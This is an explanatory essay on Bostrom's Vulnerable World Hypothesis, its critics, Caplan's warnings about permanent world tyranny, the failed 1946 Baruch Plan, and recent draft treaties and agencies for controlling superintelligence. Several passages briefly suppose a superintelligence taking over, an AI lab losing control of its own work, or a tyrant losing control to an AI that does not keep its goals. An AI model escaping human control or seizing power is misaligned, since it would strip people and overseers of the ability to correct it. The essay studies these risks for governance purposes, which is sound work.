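A worldwide police force run by people could start work before anyone knows how to build a trustworthy machine overseer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what kind of technology would make such a force necessary and how closely it would have to watch everyone. His argument is about technology in general, and AI is only one of his examples.

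### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than any particular care or wisdom.

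Nuclear weapons turned out to be a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines that he had then realised he could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but the banned students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities had been destroyed, and execute anyone who kept them.

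According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

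- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every serious crime before it happens.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

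Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis sets no date, so no number of safe years could refute it.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home |
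| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Whichever superpower strikes first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | The climate is so sensitive that emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | People proceed in good faith with a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment starts a process that converts the Earth into strange matter |

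A Type-1 technology has to be either very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

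A Type 2a catastrophe can happen without fanatics. During the Cold War each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track, mutual fear could have led to war between two governments that both preferred peace. A Type 0 catastrophe can happen by mistake, without any conflict. Scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

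### Where AI belongs

Bostrom places a race to superintelligence in Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

Bostrom gives a parallel from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Any resulting accident would have been partly a failure of coordination.

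AI could also create the other types of vulnerability, although Bostrom does not work through these cases. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus would create a Type-1 vulnerability, as would a method of training superintelligence on a home computer. A Type-2b vulnerability might arise if thousands of companies each handed a few more decisions to AI to save money, until people had lost control. A takeover by a superintelligence would be a Type-0 vulnerability only if developers had coordinated and taken as long as they thought necessary, but were still wrong about its safety.

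An authority designed for one type of threat may be useless against another. Watching every citizen might catch a person making a virus, but it would not stop two governments from racing each other.

### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

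Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. People can still avoid particularly dangerous research and speed up protective technology, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, he advises scientists not to work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium. This can delay the danger but does not help if defence remains harder than attack.

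Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Suppose that the number of willing destroyers needed to ruin civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people willing to cause such destruction, would prevent disaster only if the number needed lay between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is about 5 per cent. Bostrom similarly estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 per cent. The approach is more promising against Type 2a, where a change of attitude in a few governments could be enough. Bostrom notes that the option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

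Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery, and governments cannot restrict materials that are already everywhere. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

The remaining options are policing, which deals with individuals, and governance, which deals with states that race, fight or refuse to police their own citizens. Bostrom thinks that the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities. He writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a Type-2a problem "trivial", because the authority would simply forbid states to use the technology destructively. This is true by definition, since he means an authority that states cannot defy. He acknowledges that creating one would be difficult, and points out that decades of effort have brought only limited nuclear disarmament even though all sides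 recognised the danger.

For AI, governance matters more than policing individuals. Bostrom warns that stronger domestic surveillance could make Type-2a problems worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively. Universal surveillance would matter for AI only if individuals could train or misuse dangerous models in private, outside the large data centres that some draft treaties would open to inspectors.

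### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the sound and pictures in real time. If it detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

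Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. However, the US$140 figure is hypothetical, and he does not itemise what the tags, the computing or the officers would cost.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that the system flags all of them along with one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. To get down to 100 for every plotter, it would have to flag only one innocent person in 10,000. Bostrom expects that after home-made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for each real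 plotter. People would be much less likely to accept this before any such attack.

Bostrom thinks a reliable policing system would take many years to set up, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, so it might be too late to start building one then. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it.

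### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not recommend building the High-tech Panopticon or founding a world government. He says he has not weighed this reason against the opposing reasons, some of which he lists. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unconventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one.

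Bostrom recommends some modest steps, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories, background checks on their staff and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He also claims that only fundamental changes in policing and governance may give a *general* ability to survive black balls. A reader can accept this claim and still think the changes are not worth making.

The most unsettling consequence of Bostrom's argument is how little it requires of the authority beyond the power to act. As far as the hypothesis goes, he writes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He means that this would prevent devastation, not that it would be just. Five years later, in his paper on the cosmic host, he worried that agencies created to enforce a worldwide AI moratorium might block superintelligence permanently.

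### Doubts about the hypothesis

Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more harm with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say they make bad law. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a steady trend, because a single discovery could be catastrophic. However, a policy that affects everyone every day needs some evidence of how likely that discovery is, and Bostrom's urn metaphor does not provide any.

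The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. A mechanic can repair a car without replacing every part because he knows roughly which parts do what. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, so that they can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly allows for this when he imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. But a detailed map would create Szilard's problem, since it would help the apocalyptic residual find the black balls. Nor would it solve the AI race, in which developers carry on even though many of them already think AI may be a black ball.

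Ćirković also argues that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy the world. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković thinks creeping totalitarianism would radicalise people in the same way, which would seem to justify more surveillance. This is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. Bostrom's estimate also suggests a limited effect on Type-1 risk. If halving the apocalyptic residual reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should not increase the risk by much more. Ćirković offers his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

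Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that giving power to a global government would probably raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that critics often misread Bostrom, who claims that mass surveillance would be necessary only if, for instance, one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Even then, vaccines or protective equipment might be enough. Bostrom can accept this, because on his definition a period of vulnerability ends once people have an affordable defence. But supporters of the Panopticon would then have to show both that a technology is dangerous and that no defence is likely to arrive in time.

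Somebody would have to judge whether a technology was dangerous enough to justify worldwide policing. *Democratising Risk* calls on scholars of existential risk to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic. Democratic judgement would be difficult in Bostrom's hardest cases, where explaining the threat to voters would spread the dangerous knowledge.

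### Caplan on permanent tyranny

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) had already warned that fear of catastrophe could lead to a worse one. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he asks why the main ones did not last. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, he thinks, the weakness was succession. Both regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and they softened when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

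The new leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be unable to resist them. A totalitarian *world* government could stagnate safely, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and no foreign army to fear. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the most dangerous political development.

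In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. His answer is less reassuring if the breakthrough is a superintelligence, which might need only a short lead.

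Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

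He also concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he objects that people have often thought so and been wrong. Bostrom replies to this kind of worry in his 2019 paper, suggesting that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of tyranny if it prevented a government from building a worse one in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the project would stay careful in a panic.

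### A century of risk

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between catastrophe and tyranny. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a global authority is 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Now suppose an authority cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent but adds a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. The combined risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and the chance of either within a century is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

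| | Catastrophe, per year | Permanent tyranny, per year | Either one, over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 0.5% | 0% | 39% |
| Authority | 0.1% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Authority more prone to tyranny | 0.1% | 0.4% | 39% |

On these numbers, the authority is worth having as long as the yearly risk of tyranny stays below 0.4 per cent, where it would create as much danger as it removes.

The calculation treats catastrophe and permanent tyranny as equally bad, but they may not be. Of the 26 per cent, about 9 points are catastrophe and 17 are tyranny. If tyranny were more than about 1.8 times as bad as catastrophe, the authority would do more harm than good. Tyranny could easily be that much worse than the death of 15 per cent of the population, since the survivors might recover. Extinction is harder to compare, because people under a tyranny would at least be alive, though Caplan wonders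 whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse.

The model also assumes that the authority has already been set up peacefully. If setting it up had an 18 per cent chance of starting a ruinous war, that risk would cancel the whole benefit. The table leaves out the burden that even an authority that never became tyrannical would place on the people it watched. The yearly risks are also unlikely to stay constant. If most of the danger from AI came within ten years, an authority that took thirty years to build would bring its own risks without preventing much.

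Finally, the two risks affect each other. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An authority that turned tyrannical might therefore also become worse at noticing the catastrophes it was created to prevent.

Caplan's estimates give a rough check on the invented 0.2 per cent. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, his 25 per cent estimate for a united world is about 0.03 per cent a year. But if the world government existed for only the last 200 of those years, the rate would be about 0.14 per cent a year. He made these estimates in 2008, and AI played little part in his argument.

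### What AI changes

AI makes mass surveillance cheaper mainly by reducing the number of people needed to watch. Suppose each person has one video feed, one officer can follow ten feeds, and officers work in three shifts. Monitoring 8 billion people would take 2.4 billion officers, which no government could afford. If AI flagged only one feed in 100,000 at any moment, and each flagged feed needed an officer's full attention, 240,000 officers would be enough.

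Caplan does not think better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer. In his view, secret police could already frighten a country by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to a regime came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

AI could help a tyranny in ways that Bostrom did not consider. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought totalitarian states down. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Bostrom mentions that a centralised AI police force might reliably suppress resistance and that robots could replace workers. A ruler would then no longer depend on people who might strike or refuse to fire on a crowd. Succession would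 be less of a threat if an AI enforced a dead ruler's instructions, because the AI would not age or stop following them out of disillusionment. But developers do not yet know how to ensure that an AI reliably keeps its goals, so a tyrant who relied on one might lose control to it.

Governments could try to limit these dangers by dividing control of the surveillance system among several bodies and keeping human officers who could refuse orders. Both measures would slow the system down, but Bostrom's worst cases leave only hours to respond. Caplan proposes keeping many independent countries, so that people living under a bad government can see that a better one is possible. However, competition between independent countries also drives the AI race.

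## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and what it shows about AI

In 1946, governments came closer than at any other time to putting a dangerous technology under an authority above states. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and place the industry behind them under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about governing later technologies, including AI. It reports that the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

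The idea of international control of atomic energy began with scientists. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that nothing else could prevent an arms race. The warning had little effect on Roosevelt, who came to see Bohr as a possible security risk. After Hiroshima many more people took the idea seriously, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a scheme.

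### Why inspection was not enough

The most detailed American plan was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson chaired the government committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal chaired the five consultants who wrote it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project.

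The consultants first considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb are largely the same process. If countries owned the plants and only promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to find out what each country meant to do with the product.

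Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. But scientists with that knowledge would not want to spend their careers auditing other scientists. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people individually as well as instruments. So many foreign inspectors with special privileges would cause resentment. Any country that suspected a rival of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

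The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into explosive material and carry out weapons research. Countries could still have power stations and laboratories, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because finding a separation plant run by any country would prove a violation, whatever the country intended. The Authority would also attract good scientists, because it would do research as well as policing.

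The scheme was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if each seized the plants on its soil, none would be far ahead. As another safeguard, the report proposed that the Authority "denature" its fuel to make it useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is technically impossible.

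### Baruch's plan for punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed the plan. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the text of his speech to the commission on 14 June.

Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other countries time to act together or alone. An article by Los Alamos National Laboratory compares their approach to the Geneva Protocol because it depended more on openness and cooperation than on penalties. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the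 United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto its own punishment. Baruch proposed removing this veto for such offences. He said there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

American newspapers liked the speech, but TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought it was also pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war, whether or not the Security Council had voted. In the game of the two developers, a fine changed their behaviour because an authority could collect it, but nobody could have collected a fine from the Soviet Union without a war. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch stressed the veto so much in public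 that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

Baruch also gave private companies a larger part in mining and refining, and wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

### Who would disarm first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report from the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). The Soviet plan kept the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control was working. Neither his plan nor the earlier Acheson–Lilienthal report set a date for this.

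Each side asked the other to take the first serious risk. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. But the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If it disarmed first, it would have little leverage left to persuade Stalin to admit inspectors.

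A schedule can help by reducing the risk of moving first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would gain 4 from a completed deal, but whichever moves first loses 6 if the other backs out. Moving first is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 60 per cent likely to carry on. If they divide the deal into ten equal exchanges, the first mover risks only 0.6 before it sees a response. Provided that one response is enough to show that the other side will finish, moving first is worthwhile if the other side is more than about 13 per cent likely to carry on.

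Atomic control was hard to divide like this. A country could rebuild bombs it had given up, but it could not make the locations of its mines and laboratories secret again after disclosing them. The Soviet government had reason to worry about who would use this information, because several American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum: the Soviet Union should accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. American planners had great difficulty finding such targets, and inspectors could have found them. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a basic obstacle to arms control, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other open to attack.

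### The vote of December 1946

Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October one of his scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on papers from Stalin's archive, reports that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

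By then Baruch was pressing for a vote. On 20 December the commission approved his plan in principle by 10 votes to 0. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that Poland abstained and that Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. The final vote came on 30 December, after 82 meetings by TIME's count. Ten members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Australia's diplomats listed Gromyko's objections in a cable that day, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946). He objected that the report did not put control under the Security Council, that its rule on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that it did not make a ban on the bomb the first step.

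The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan, including its proposal to remove the veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947", though token debate continued. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's scheme by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union opposed, according to a US chronology in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

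### Whether the offer was serious

Some historians think the American offer was never meant to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's suggestion that Baruch may have designed an "obvious propaganda ploy". They find that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The plan's schedule supports this view, since the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn with little loss. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took the opposite view in its foreword to the congressional study *The Baruch Plan*, calling the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control.

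These accounts are partly about different people. There is good evidence that Oppenheimer and the other consultants believed in their scheme. Baruch wanted a deal only if it required no substantial sacrifice from the United States, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the country should keep the weapon until war was abolished.

A second explanation is that Stalin would have refused any offer. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko had reason to present the failure as nobody's fault, but the archives also suggest that Stalin's main aim in the talks was to deny the Americans any political benefit from their atomic monopoly.

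Other historians blame confusion and personality. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it, and the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over who would control atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength, could have changed the result.

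American overconfidence also mattered. Many officials cared little about an arms race because they expected to win it. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves dismissed Soviet industry as an oxcart beside America's automobile, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, when in fact it ended four years after Hiroshima. A country that leads in AI could similarly overestimate how long it can safely delay an agreement.

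### What came instead

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made those checks compulsory for most of the world. The treaty let the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

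| | Who runs the dangerous plants | Who punishes violations | When existing bombs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | The Authority | No fixed penalties; other countries respond to the warning | At a later stage, with no date |
| Baruch Plan | The Authority, with a larger role for private firms in mining and refining | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | Once controls are working |
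| Gromyko's plan | Countries | National courts, and the Security Council subject to the veto | Within three months |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Countries | The Security Council, subject to the veto | No date |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to the system that the consultants had rejected. A member may run its own uranium enrichment plant if it declares the plant and admits inspectors, so having a plant is not evidence of a violation. Any member can also leave with three months' notice. Almost every country has joined, because the treaty requires governments to give up much less than the 1946 plan would have.

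Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. They are the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. That is fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The treaty only partly explains the difference, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build weapons.

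Inspection has a mixed record.

- **Iraq in the 1980s.** Inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a large secret weapons programme. They learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. One of its methods for enriching uranium was so old that few experts expected anyone to use it, much as the consultants had warned.
- **South Africa.** The government built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its records and plants and found no sign that it had kept any weapons material back.
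- **North Korea.** In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. No penalty or deal stopped the programme for good. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- **Iraq in 2003.** Inspectors reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

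After the first failure in Iraq, the IAEA gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors caught the violation, as Baruch would have wanted, but the great powers could not agree on a punishment that worked. Ending the veto might not have helped much, since the likely alternative to a weak penalty was war on the Korean peninsula.

### Uranium and chips

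Several people now want to apply the nuclear example to AI, and some have drafted proposals for an agency modelled on the IAEA. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, are hopeful about such precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons. Signore Galilei is more sceptical, and suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe raise many of the objections to their own comparison and say that none of the historical cases is a clean analogy.

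Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium, because they are scarce and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model were 100,000 today and halved every year, it would be about 100 in ten years. Controlling such ordinary equipment would start to resemble controlling clay or iron, which the consultants were relieved to rule out as sources of atomic energy.

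A finished model is also much easier to steal than a uranium plant. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants would need up to 12 months to make a bomb, which was already too little time for a debate. A country that seized a data centre holding a superintelligence could use the superintelligence at once, and could copy it. Spreading data centres around the world, as the consultants planned to do with the plants, would therefore do little to protect anyone if an AI authority collapsed.

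Nuclear technology had civilian as well as military uses, as the consultants' trouble with inspection shows, but in 1946 the civilian uses were narrow and mostly still hopes. The Authority could have taken over every dangerous plant without disturbing most of the economy. AI is already used throughout the economy, and the same chips can run a hospital's software or train an AI weapon. An authority that owned all the large data centres would control much of the world's industry. One that controlled only the training of the most capable models would be closer to the 1946 design, but it would have to decide which models those were and keep revising that decision as the technology improved.

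In the 1940s the negotiating governments also owned the bomb programmes. Private companies now do most of the work on AI. A government can license a company or forbid it to train a model, so Zaidi and Dafoe went too far in expecting companies to continue regardless of what governments did. But a government would have to control its own companies before it could make promises to another country, and those companies can lobby against the promises.

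Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences that make AI harder to control:

- A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from more, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further advance stops being useful.
- Everyone could see what happened to Hiroshima, but people may have to decide about AI before it has caused a comparable disaster.
- A bomb is not intelligent and does not adapt, so its accidents are easier to prevent.

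They also mention some advantages today. The great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their interests conflict less completely. This 2021 judgement may be too hopeful, although the United States and China did agree in 2026 to hold talks about AI. Their most encouraging finding is that a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon made it official policy to give it up, on conditions. A proposal that sounds naive in ordinary times can become official policy when people are frightened enough.

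In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI instead blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and says that the power they give up in arms control is largely symbolic. The second claim does not fit 1946, when Stalin would have had to let foreigners find his laboratories and Truman would have had to give up the weapon he was relying on to defend Europe.

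Baruch wanted the authority proposed in 1946 to lead the world in atomic research and to have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a violation. Applying the same principle to AI would be especially dangerous, because the authority would have to develop the most advanced AI itself. With no rivals, it could take its time, but it might still lose control of what it built or use it to rule everyone else.

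The weaker Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids that danger by leaving the technology with the countries that already have it. This made sense for nuclear weapons because every additional owner added to the risk. With superintelligence, the greatest risk may come from whoever is ahead. A treaty that only stopped other countries from catching up would not restrain the developers most likely to build it first. It could also come too late. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that.

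## Draft treaties and agencies to control superintelligence

A treaty that restrained the leading AI developers would have to go further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 2023 several groups have proposed terms for such a treaty. The proposals differ mainly over whether the agency running it would inspect other people's work, do the most dangerous work itself, or prevent anyone from doing that work.

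### Inspection, a single laboratory or a ban

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues, suggested that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Its main proposal, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, was an agency like the IAEA for every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they released their models. Companies would keep working towards superintelligence. The Decoder reported that Altman and his colleagues thought stopping this work would take a "global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

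Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors might recognise a superintelligence only after it exists.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that a single secure laboratory do all AI research beyond a set level of capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.) A worldwide moratorium would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computer processing, or compute. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) add that the laboratory would have an isolated network and staff with security clearances. It would develop advanced AI only when world leaders and experts had decided this was safe.

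The laboratory, like an AI version of the 1946 authority, might lose control of its own work or use it to seize power. To reduce the political danger, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, under rules that made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

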